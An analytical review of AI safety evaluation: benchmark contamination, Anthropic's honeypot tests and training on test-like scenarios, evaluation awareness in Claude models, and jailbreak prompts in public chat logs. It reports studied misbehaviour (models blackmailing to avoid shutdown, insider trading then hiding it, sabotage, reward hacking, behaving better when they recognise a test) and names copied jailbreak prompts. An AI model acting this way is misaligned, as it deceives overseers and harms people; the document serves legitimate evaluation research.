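*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) gives one of the few estimates of how much shared style contributes to test scores. It uses prompts from WildJailbreak to test methods for detecting harmful prompts. Some of these methods learn from WildGuardMix. Both datasets draw on WildChat, so a reviewer objected that the training and test data were not independent.

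In reply, the researchers picked out 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared very few two-word sequences with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it. Scores fell by 2 to 3 points on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. This small drop may not be due to shared style, because the chosen prompts used tactics such as fictional framing and role play with several characters, which may be harder to detect. Sampling error is also around two points for 412 prompts and a score near 95. Still, if familiar style were responsible for most of these detectors' success, scores would probably have fallen much further. The result may not hold for a chatbot's refusals, because a model that detects harm does not always refuse to help.

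Testing a model on prompts outside its developer's usual set gives a rougher estimate. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later family of open models, reuses the safety tests from Tulu 3 and reports running them during training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies two other tests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, to Olmo 3 models at successive stages of training.

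| Olmo 3, seven billion parameters | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After the first stage of fine-tuning (Instruct version) | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final model (Instruct version) | 3.9% | 9.8% |

The improvement carried over to both tests, so the model learned more than how to pass the developer's own set. But SORRY-Bench is less independent than it looks, because Golchin and Wetter count it among the derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench. In the final model, unsafe answers fell by 90% on SORRY-Bench and by 72% on AILuminate, and familiar wording could explain the larger drop on SORRY-Bench. However, the tests also differ in difficulty and subject, and the reductions were 92% and 86% after the first stage of training, so most of the gap appeared later.

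A direct measurement would compare the style of training data and test prompts, then check whether models score better on tests that resemble their training data. It could adapt the method Hsiung, Pang and colleagues developed in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) to study whether safety training wears off faster when a model's later training data resembles its safety data.

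They worked in three steps:

1. They put each example, including its answer, through a chat model without safety training, and recorded the model's internal numbers at the last token.
2. For each safety example, they calculated the average cosine similarity to the examples in the later training data.
3. They ranked the safety examples by this average and built three safety training sets of equal size, from the top of the ranking, the bottom and a random selection.

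The researchers then trained a separate Llama 2 model on each set, gave all the models the same further training, and measured how harmful their answers became. In one comparison, the model with high-similarity safety data had a harmfulness score of 27.67%, and the one with low-similarity data had a score of 17.33%. But when the further training used openly harmful examples and the researchers added no extra defence, the model with 5,000 low-similarity safety examples did slightly worse than the high-similarity one (69.67% against 67.00%).

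These results compare two sets of training data, so they don't show whether similarity inflates a test score. To find out, researchers could compare the earlier training data with test prompts instead of the later training data. This comparison should leave out the answers, since similar refusals would make unrelated requests look alike. Researchers would then train one model on safety examples that resemble the test and another on examples that don't, keeping the mix of harms the same. If the first model did better on the test but no better on the same requests in a different style, its higher score would come from the familiar style.

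Part of this work is already feasible for open models. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes computing embeddings for three entire datasets used to fine-tune Olmo 3, including two million prompts with answers, and for a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining data.

### A published prompt on which models did worse

In January 2026, Daan Henselmans and Arno Libert of the Aithos Foundation reported in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* that two models, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, broke the rules more often on a published prompt than on much shorter versions of it. This seemed to be the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a leaked test will make a model look too safe.

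The prompt is a honeypot scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn released in November 2023. It gives a model the chance to trade on inside information, and GPT-4 often did so and then hid it. Henselmans and Libert made 200 versions with the same meaning, 50 at each of four lengths: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. They ran each version 100 times per model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

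Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs on the published prompt and at similar rates on versions of similar length, but almost never on much shorter versions and rarely on much longer ones. Llama 3.3 also behaved well on the much shorter versions, but made the trade in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt. The fuller write-up, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, contradicts itself about how Llama 3.3 handled much longer versions, describing near-perfect refusal in one passage and frequent, highly variable violations in another.

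Henselmans and Libert suspect that the prompt had entered the models' training data and created a narrow blind spot, which is possible. A leaked prompt's effect on a safety score should depend on what accompanied it in training. A safety example that pairs the prompt with a refusal would encourage refusal and raise the score, while a research paper that pairs it with GPT-4's insider trading might encourage imitation and lower the score.

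But the study doesn't show that contamination caused these failures. No one checked the training data, and Claude Haiku 3, which Aithos says should never have seen the prompt, showed a milder version of the same pattern. Aithos suggests that for such older models, the prompt's length, structure and framing are effective at provoking the behaviour. The same explanation could cover Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. Researchers who set out to demonstrate misconduct have reason to publish a prompt that produces it, so we should expect many rewritten versions to work less well, whether or not the original leaked into training data.

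Claude Sonnet 4 made no illegal trades on any version of the prompt. Aithos contrasts this with Haiku 3 and concludes that the newer model had learned the rule itself instead of reacting to particular wordings. The result does show that Sonnet 4 was insensitive to wording within this scenario. It also shows that publication need not produce a blind spot, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 about a year and a half after the prompt came out. But all 200 versions use the same insider-trading plot. A model trained on many such scenarios could pass every version without having learned a rule that it would apply to, say, falsified safety records. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing the plot as well as the wording.

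### What outsiders can infer about closed companies

Companies' publications give only a partial view of the tests they use. Of the 29 model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined in 2024, 13 reported results on at least one open safety dataset. Those 13 releases used 14 open datasets in total, six of them only once. The most common were TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (eight releases), and BBQ, which tests for social bias (six). Neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was among the top five. The recurring phrases in those two sets are therefore better evidence about the tests researchers favour than about those companies were reporting at the time.

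Some later reports are more informative. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives results on six public safety datasets. R1 did about as well as other leading models overall but clearly worse on HarmBench, mainly because of questions about intellectual property. A weakness concentrated in one subject suggests a difference in what the developer chose to prohibit or train on, and is not evidence of unfamiliar wording.

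Golchin and Wetter had no access to private data, so they argue from how the models behave. Their rewriting method drew only on public tests but worked on every model they tried. To extend this result to private data, they must also assume that the method would not have worked so widely unless companies' tests and training methods depended on similar cues. They also point out that these models had been rated reasonably safe on both internal and public tests.

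They conclude that internal tests and safety training "likely" rely too much on similar cues. They omit "likely" in their list of contributions, where they write that they "present evidence" that such cues affect internal tests and training methods in a similar way.

The method's wide success is well supported, apart from the doubts about grading discussed earlier. The argument depends most on its premise about what explains that success, but that premise has the least support. A method can work on a model for reasons unrelated to the data that inspired it. Suppose someone invents a way to open one brand of lock and finds that it opens every other brand. The manufacturers may have copied one another's designs, or the method may exploit something that all locks need.

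Earlier sections gave three rival explanations: models may trust invented settings too much, they may have learned from ordinary text which words go with harm, or some rewritten requests may hide their purpose too well. Each of these could affect every developer's models even without shared wording in private datasets.

The method's success is weaker evidence that a company's safety data depends on these cues if the method would often succeed anyway. Suppose someone puts the probability of dependence at 50% before seeing the experiment, and the method would succeed 95% of the time if the data does depend on the cues. If it would succeed only 20% of the time otherwise, seeing it succeed raises the probability of dependence to 83% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20)). But if the invented setting is enough to fool most models, and the method would succeed 70% of the time even without such dependence, the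 probability rises only to 58%. Success against ten models doesn't multiply the evidence by ten, because one common weakness could explain all ten results.

Since these models gave harmful answers to most of the rewritten requests, an internal test containing many similar requests should have produced alarming scores. The companies nevertheless judged the models reasonably safe, so their tests probably contained few such requests, unless they graded the answers much more leniently. Such a gap in coverage wouldn't show that the tests were full of phrases like "without getting caught", because a test can leave out disguised requests without relying on blunt ones. It also wouldn't show how the training data was worded.

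The inference makes it somewhat more likely that companies' private training data and tests share wording. There are also independent reasons to expect this, such as the use of the same lists of risks and the reuse of older datasets. The inference does not show how much wording is shared or how far this raises any company's scores. A company could provide an estimate by comparing its private training data with its private tests, checking for both copied text and similar style, and publishing the percentages without releasing any prompts. Golchin and Wetter report that they shared their findings with the affected companies and worked with them on improvements, so those companies know of the question. For now, the most direct evidence from a closed company is Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

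## What happens when a developer trains on test-like data

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling one of Anthropic's tests, then compared the results with those from training on quite different data. The test consists of honeypot scenarios, so the training scenarios that resemble it mainly share its plot rather than alarming phrases.

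### Training on scenarios like those in the test

In a typical scenario from this test, a model handles email for a fictional company. It learns from the messages that the person planning to shut it down is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or use the affair to blackmail that person. Other scenarios tempt it to sabotage a rival AI's research or to frame a user for a crime. Averaged over the three kinds of scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

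Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure as the original test. Each gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Sonnet 4's initial training ended before Anthropic published the test, so the model couldn't have memorised it, and any gain had to come from the resemblance between the new scenarios and the test.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. This lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then kept the same kind of scenario but generated better answers by adding an instruction to the system prompt. One such instruction told the model to oppose deception and to argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so Sonnet 4 saw only the scenario and the answer. The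 new answers were more likely to discuss why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many of the old ones had simply passed over it. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% with the best instruction, and to about 1% when they nearly tripled the amount of data.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypot test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
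| Test-like scenarios, answers with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first result, training on 10,000 transcripts that all showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test hardly changed the score. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the worry about overlap, which is that training on test-like data raises the score. One likely reason for the small change is that Sonnet 4 already behaved this way in nearly four-fifths of cases, so more examples of the same behaviour taught it little.

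### Advice to users instead

The last row of the table describes very different data, conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, suggests who should be involved in the decision and asks what went wrong in an earlier incident. It has no tools to misuse, and nobody is threatening to replace it. Yet three million tokens of these conversations lowered misbehaviour on the honeypot test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did.

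Most of the improvement again came from the quality of the answers. As a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Training data therefore didn't have to resemble the test to produce a good score, and resemblance alone wasn't enough.

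Training on test-like data made the test score a less reliable guide to how the model behaved elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, in which one AI model puts another through long and varied situations and a judge grades the behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit. The model trained on advice got the best overall result.

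This is why they call test-like training risky. A developer with only the honeypot test would have seen misbehaviour fall from 22% to 1% and concluded that about 95% of the problem was gone. The audit showed no such improvement. After the training, the honeypot test could no longer reveal that something was wrong with the model, although much of what was wrong remained. Advice data avoids this because it doesn't train the model on the test's scenarios, so a better score is some evidence that the training carries over to new situations.

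But the advice data wasn't wholly independent of the test. The researchers generated it starting from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest. They also compared many versions of their datasets using honeypot scores. With enough versions, some will do well on a test partly by luck or through some quirk of that test, even if no training example resembles it. The audit result makes this less of a concern because it comes from a separate set of situations.

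### What the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card disclosed

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on test-like scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) describes a test of about 52,000 prompts from an expanded honeypot suite, half of them run with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice, or about 0.004% of the time. Earlier Claude models had consistently crossed ethical boundaries in these settings.

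In the passage reporting this result, Anthropic did not mention that the model had trained on similar scenarios. It did warn that Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than its predecessors to consider whether it was in a test, and that this made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict.

The disclosure came 17 pages later, in a list of datasets for a study of the model's internal workings. Anthropic described one dataset, a set of synthetic honeypots, as "from a distribution very similar to ones we used in training". The list also included the research sabotage, financial crime and blackmail tests, without a similar note. Readers who noticed the description would still have had to work out for themselves that training on similar honeypots affected the headline figure.

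Anthropic was clearer two months later, stating in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that Opus 4.5, unlike Sonnet 4.5, had never been trained on prompts resembling honeypots of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues added the experimental evidence in May 2026, when Sonnet 4.5 had been in use for more than seven months.

Sonnet 4.5 also did well on broader tests. Its score for misaligned behaviour in the automated audit was less than half that of Sonnet 4, previously Anthropic's best model on this measure, and it improved on every measure of harmful autonomous action. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an early version that learned it would be replaced acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 on its tasks, compared with rates of up to 12%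 for other models.

Sonnet 4.5 was therefore probably safer than Sonnet 4, not just better at one test. But Anthropic had also rebuilt its safety training, with new specifications, data and algorithms, so the audit result doesn't show that the honeypot scenarios helped. Kutasov and colleagues isolated the scenarios' effect much better and found no such benefit. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had expanded its safety training to cover behaviour broadly similar to some of what it was testing, so the audit wasn't entirely separate from training.

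Opus 4.5 also never misbehaved on Anthropic's honeypot tests, although it had not trained on such scenarios. But Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from Sonnet 4.5's training data. A buyer who saw only the honeypot scores would have had no reason to expect this difference. The honeypot data may not be the cause, because the models differ in other ways, including much of their safety training.

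### From chat training to agentic tests

Anthropic needed new safety data because its models were starting to do things its old data didn't cover. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety data consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this had been enough for chatbots but wasn't enough when the same models worked as agents. They suggest that in situations the safety data doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned in its initial training, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines.

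One of their findings supports this account. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI character a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't change the ethics of sabotage, so the effect of the safety training must depend partly on whether the model is playing Claude, the character the training was meant to shape.

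Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) describes a more pronounced version of the same gap. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour on chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training worked better than training with chat-style prompts alone.

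Kutasov and colleagues also found that small changes to the format of chat data made performance on the honeypot tests improve faster during training. They added tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to training prompts that contained harmful requests, and left the requests themselves unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task. The researchers credit the greater diversity of the data, which is plausible. But the honeypot prompts also contain tools and elaborate instructions, so the changes made the training data more like the test as well, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

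The advice data shows that training on conversations can improve behaviour in agentic tests, at least when the answers explain their reasoning well. Another approach is to teach the model the reasoning before training it on examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between initial training and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents about its specification, the text that sets out how it should behave.

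In a toy experiment on this stage, researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained certain preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples expressing those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The examples fitted either rule, so the documents determined which one each model learned.

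Li and colleagues then tried the method on the agentic misalignment test with two Qwen models, using a specification that discussed self-preservation. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges without tools. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left it at 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, this simpler method did about as well on one of the models, where both approaches brought misbehaviour close to zero.

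The researchers also compared specifications and found that a bare list of rules worked better when they added either reasons or more detailed rules. Some models had reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. One Qwen model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with reasons.

These results support the idea that teaching a model reasons helps it in unfamiliar situations, but the support isn't very broad. Li and colleagues' main safety result and most of Kutasov and colleagues' evidence come from the same family of scenarios. Kutasov, *Teaching Claude Why*'s first author, also advised Li and colleagues. The specification dealt directly with the temptation in the test, so the documents and the test shared a subject despite their different formats.

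OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is much less encouraging. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

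How much the documents mattered depended on how closely the test resembled them:

| Test | Relation to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about AI scenarios | The documents grew out of these questions | Clear differences in the expected order |
| Multiple-choice questions from a textbook on AI safety | Slightly further away | Smaller differences |
| Chat tests, including deception and blackmail | Further away | Both kinds of document generally matched or beat no documents, with no consistent gap between good and bad |
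| Agentic tests, including cheating on impossible coding tasks | Furthest away | No significant difference on average |

A developer who reported only the first row could have claimed that the documents made the model better behaved, which would have been true on that test but false for the model's work as an agent. On some tests, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI could not explain this, but suggested that training on descriptions of failures might make them more salient to a model and so help later training prevent them.

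The results from the two companies conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues found that the documents and fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour worked far better together than either alone, and OpenAI deliberately left such examples out. OpenAI's documents were also fictional scenarios that mostly showed what an AI did, rather than discussions of a developer's specification. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution survived later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmful behaviour, whereas OpenAI's targeted correct answers. It seems likely that such documents help mainly as preparation for safety training, and that their effect fades if no safety training follows.

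### When the model recognises the test

Shared style can teach a model a response that fits the test and little else. It can also make scores misleading by showing the model that it is in a test. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of artificial temptations and rewards it for resisting them. The scenarios combine features that seldom occur together in real offices, such as a threat to the AI, a secret in the inbox and a chance to act unobserved. The model may learn to associate these features with tests and to be especially careful when they appear. New test scenarios with different people and companies would still have the same features.

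Such features recur in two of the synthetic honeypots that Anthropic prints in the Sonnet 4.5 card. In one, the model could delete evidence of misconduct, and in the other it could falsify revenue records. Both include a maintenance window during which nobody would log or audit the model's actions.

A formula shows how recognition affects a score:

misbehaviour on the test = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

Here a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, m₁ is its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and m₀ is the rate when it doesn't. In an invented example, m₁ = 0 and m₀ = 10%. If the model recognises the test in 20% of runs, it misbehaves in 8% of all runs. If further training raises recognition to 80%, the overall rate drops to 2%. The score is four times better, but the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real work that it doesn't mistake for a test.

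Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested much more often than earlier models did. The UK AI Security Institute found that it did so unprompted in 16.6% of its outputs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research counted unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness was partly responsible for the low deception rates it had measured. But when the institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test, the model was no better at telling than its predecessors, so the increase apparently came mainly from the model considering the question more often.

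**Suppressing the awareness.** Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test and scoring the rest gives m₀ only if the model always mentions its suspicions. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the awareness inside the model. It found patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal numbers associated with ideas such as fiction, fake content or being under test, then shifted the numbers in the opposite direction.

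| Scenarios | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Normal misbehaviour | Highest misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random patterns of the same strength produced no misbehaviour on the synthetic honeypots, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 had originally refused to delete incriminating files and hadn't mentioned a test. It deleted them when its awareness of being tested was suppressed, so unspoken awareness may have contributed to the original refusal.

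The size of the effect varied widely across datasets. Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the synthetic honeypots, which is too close to 8–9% to distinguish with only the 100 prompts Anthropic tried. On these scenarios, awareness could explain most of the improvement between models. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, and awareness explains at most a small part of the improvement. Anthropic also described the synthetic honeypots as very similar to its training data. This is the pattern one would expect if test-like training taught the model to recognise tests, but a comparison of so few datasets can't establish that.

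These estimates could be too high or too low. They may be too high because the 8–9% comes from the most effective of 14 patterns, most of the others produced less misbehaviour or none, and the intervention may have weakened the model's reasoning in general. They may be too low because Sonnet 4.5 may have recognised some tests in ways that the researchers failed to suppress. Anthropic found no sign of intentional deception, and suggested that noticing a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. Even without deception, the score is misleading, because real situations might not provide that reminder.

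### Tracing awareness to the training data

Anthropic had some reason to suspect its own training data. It compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the finished model and found that patterns associated with fake, fictional or machine-generated text had become stronger on the honeypot tests. For the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the model's remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. During training, the model had also made comments very similar to those it later made in tests, mostly in scenarios about high-stakes decisions by agents. Anthropic wrote that it expected the model's awareness of being tested to be related to its broader safety training, but did not have a complete picture.

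For Opus 4.5, the company removed several categories of training data that it suspected were causing talk of tests, including the honeypot-like scenarios. It added nothing designed to discourage such talk. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during the rest of training and ended at a similar level.

Anthropic now suspects a different part of the training, which taught Opus 4.5 to think about why a user might be asking for something. A model that has learned to do this will sometimes conclude that the user may be testing it. If that is right, even data that looks nothing like a honeypot can make a model more alert to tests. When the researchers had Opus 4.5 write the user's side of honeypot conversations, it sometimes wrote that the conversation was a test, and occasionally included instructions for grading the transcript.

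These results don't show which data caused the models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic removed several things at once, from a model that also differed from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways. Awareness fell in the early version, which suggests that the removed data had contributed, but it later rose, so that data wasn't the only cause. Haiku 4.5 had trained on honeypot-like scenarios and was the Claude model most prone to reason about being tested, which is consistent with such training raising awareness but doesn't prove it. OpenAI listed awareness as something its midtraining experiments did not control for. Documents about AI safety might make a model more alert to tests instead of better behaved.

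Awareness of being tested seems to have influenced Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the results on research sabotage and framing people for crimes did not change, and blackmail rose slightly under some of the interventions. But Opus 4.5 still talked about testing so much in these scenarios that Anthropic stopped using them as its main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour.

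## How real malicious requests are worded, and what developers conclude from their scores

Refusal tests measure how a model responds to other people's requests, whereas honeypot tests measure what it does on its own initiative. The value of refusal tests therefore depends on whether their prompts resemble the requests people actually send. Golchin and Wetter think the resemblance is poor. They write that even minimally skilled attackers rarely use overt language because it easily triggers safety mechanisms. They also cite research on deception and evasion, but most of it predates chatbots and concerns other targets, such as people, spam filters and image classifiers. They argue from general principles and do not count real requests.

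The claim that real attackers hide their intent overlooks people who have never asked a chatbot for help with a crime. They don't know which words lead to a refusal, and may find out only after trying the obvious ones. Golchin and Wetter also include hidden intent in their definition of a real-world attack, so bluntly asking how to steal an identity doesn't count as one, and no evidence could contradict the claim. It is more useful to ask how many harmful requests are blunt, and who sends them.

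### What public chat logs contain

Three public collections of conversations partly show how real malicious requests are worded. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains about 10,000 labelled opening messages to a demonstration of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The researchers set aside messages that an automated tool rated as clearly harmless and read the rest themselves. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from the same demonstration and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains transcripts from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models.

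| Collection | Period | Toxic user messages | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | March to April 2023 | 7.10% of opening messages | 1.75% of opening messages |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English part | April to August 2023 | 3.65% | 0.43% |
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | 10.46% | 9,845 uses of seven copied prompts |

The LMSYS figures in the table come from *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026). The paper uses toxicity labels from OpenAI's moderation filter and a separate search for phrases typical of jailbreaks, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions.

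Openly toxic messages seem to be much more common than recognisable jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues defined jailbreaks as toxic messages in which the user deliberately tries to trick the chatbot with text that seems harmless. About a quarter of the toxic messages in their data were jailbreaks. The rest weren't all blunt, since they also found toxicity in friendly-sounding questions. But if "attackers" includes everyone who asks for something a chatbot should refuse, the claim that attackers rarely write bluntly doesn't hold in these logs.

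Most of these people wanted sexual content rather than the kind of help with crime requested in AdvBench prompts. Sexual content made up 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged in WildChat, and it appeared in 62% of the flagged LMSYS conversations. People looking for erotica have less to hide than people planning fraud, so the overall counts don't show how people word requests for help with fraud, hacking or weapons. That wording matters most for Golchin and Wetter's claim.

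The counts also miss many disguised requests, because automated filters work best on blunt language. On Lin and colleagues' test data, OpenAI's filter caught only 11.7% of toxic messages and 10.5% of jailbreaks. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 messages that neither of their methods had flagged and found four that should have been counted. That sample is too small for a reliable rate, but it suggests the true number of harmful messages is considerably higher than the table shows.

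*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) is a larger study with the same problem. It compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, using 2.2 million conversations, including some from participants at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. Almost all the differences were negligible. The largest was in length, and even there a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than an ordinary one only about 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues concluded that there is a practical ceiling on how sophisticated human attackers become.

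However, they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5 for toxicity. This threshold could count a crude insult as an attack and would treat a polite request with a hidden purpose as ordinary conversation. Their results show that people who write toxic messages don't write elaborate ones, but not how often attackers disguise their requests, because the scoring leaves out most disguised requests.

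In 2023, people often had no need to disguise a malicious request, because they could get an answer by asking directly. Vicuna-13B handled almost half of the LMSYS conversations, and in 85% of those where the filter flagged something the user wrote, it also flagged something the model wrote. Models now refuse far more, so people who still want such answers have probably changed how they ask, and these logs are too old to show it.

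The services also attracted different people. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B contained flagged user messages, compared with only 3% of those with a Llama 2 model. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of opening messages containing harassment varied 36-fold between models, or 15-fold after they removed duplicates. Since a model can't provoke an opening message, they attribute most of the variation to who chooses which model. They warn against treating their rates as typical of chatbots in general. The share of attackers who use familiar wording, which is part of the formula in the first section, therefore differs by service and perhaps by model.

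### Harmful requests that look ordinary

A harmful request can contain no alarming words even if nobody has tried to disguise it. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) uses 144 misuse tasks to test agents that operate a phone for their user. Many consist of everyday actions, such as sending a message, posting a comment or writing a review. The harm lies in what the message says, or in the purpose and scale of the whole operation. The agents refused openly malicious tasks far more often than covert ones, although the covert ones included online fraud.

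This supports part of Golchin and Wetter's position, but for a different reason. They think attackers choose mild wording to get past safeguards. But a fraudster who asks an agent to send 50 friendly messages is just describing the job. As models take on more such work, more harmful instructions may sound ordinary, whether or not the people writing them know about safeguards. Researchers wrote the phone tasks, however, so the tasks show that such requests are possible and that agents often accept them, but not how common they are.

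### Careless users, persistent amateurs and skilled attackers

A refusal score could measure how a model behaves towards several groups of people, and blunt test prompts resemble what some of these groups write much more closely than what others write.

**Careless users** ask for what they want without thinking about safeguards. They may be curious, angry or drunk, and many would give up after one refusal. Their requests are fairly similar to blunt test prompts, so a high score on those prompts roughly indicates how reliably the model would refuse them. Even a model that had learned only to react to alarming words would refuse most of these users.

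Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the strength of this evidence. Suppose we don't know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of such requests, and it gives none on a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The result favours the lower rate by a factor of

((1 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.01))⁵²⁰ ≈ 14

That is strong evidence, but if the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same perfect score would favour the lower one by a factor of only 1.3. Blunt tests of ordinary size can therefore rule out common failures but not rare ones. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and that they represent what the people in question would write. AdvBench's prompts are not independent, because many are near-copies of each other.

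The meaning of a safety score depends on the subject of the requests, even when users are careless. For each category of request, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share that a model fails to refuse by how common the category is in real use. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its adjustable filters off, refused about 70% to 92% of requests depending on the category, but the estimated frequency of harmful answers in real use differed several hundredfold between categories. The paper presents these as rough estimates, but they show that a plain average over test categories doesn't describe any actual group of users.

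**Persistent amateurs** try again after a refusal, often with tricks that other people invented. WildChat contains many jailbreak prompts copied word for word from the internet. Zhao, Ren and colleagues tracked the seven most prominent:

| Copied prompt | Share of answers flagged as toxic | Users | Average uses per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMommy | 71% | 45 | 6.1 |
| NsfwGPT | 68% | 294 | 5.7 |
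| EroticaChan | 66% | 88 | 10.0 |
| Narotica | 62% | 211 | 18.5 |
| 4chan user | 61% | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 38% | 72 | 4.9 |
| Do Anything Now | 16% | 531 | 4.4 |

People who used one of these prompts typically came back to it several times. More people tried Do Anything Now than any other prompt, but it worked least often, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models against the most famous trick. The prompts also seem to serve different purposes. Judging by their names, several are for erotica, which a toxicity filter readily flags.

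Zeng and colleagues found similar copying in the LMSYS data, where 6,403 matches for jailbreak phrases came from 2,199 different texts. The jailbreaks were concentrated in opening messages, whereas insults and threats became more common later in the conversation. Most people who used a jailbreak therefore seem to have had one ready beforehand, rather than turning to one after a refusal.

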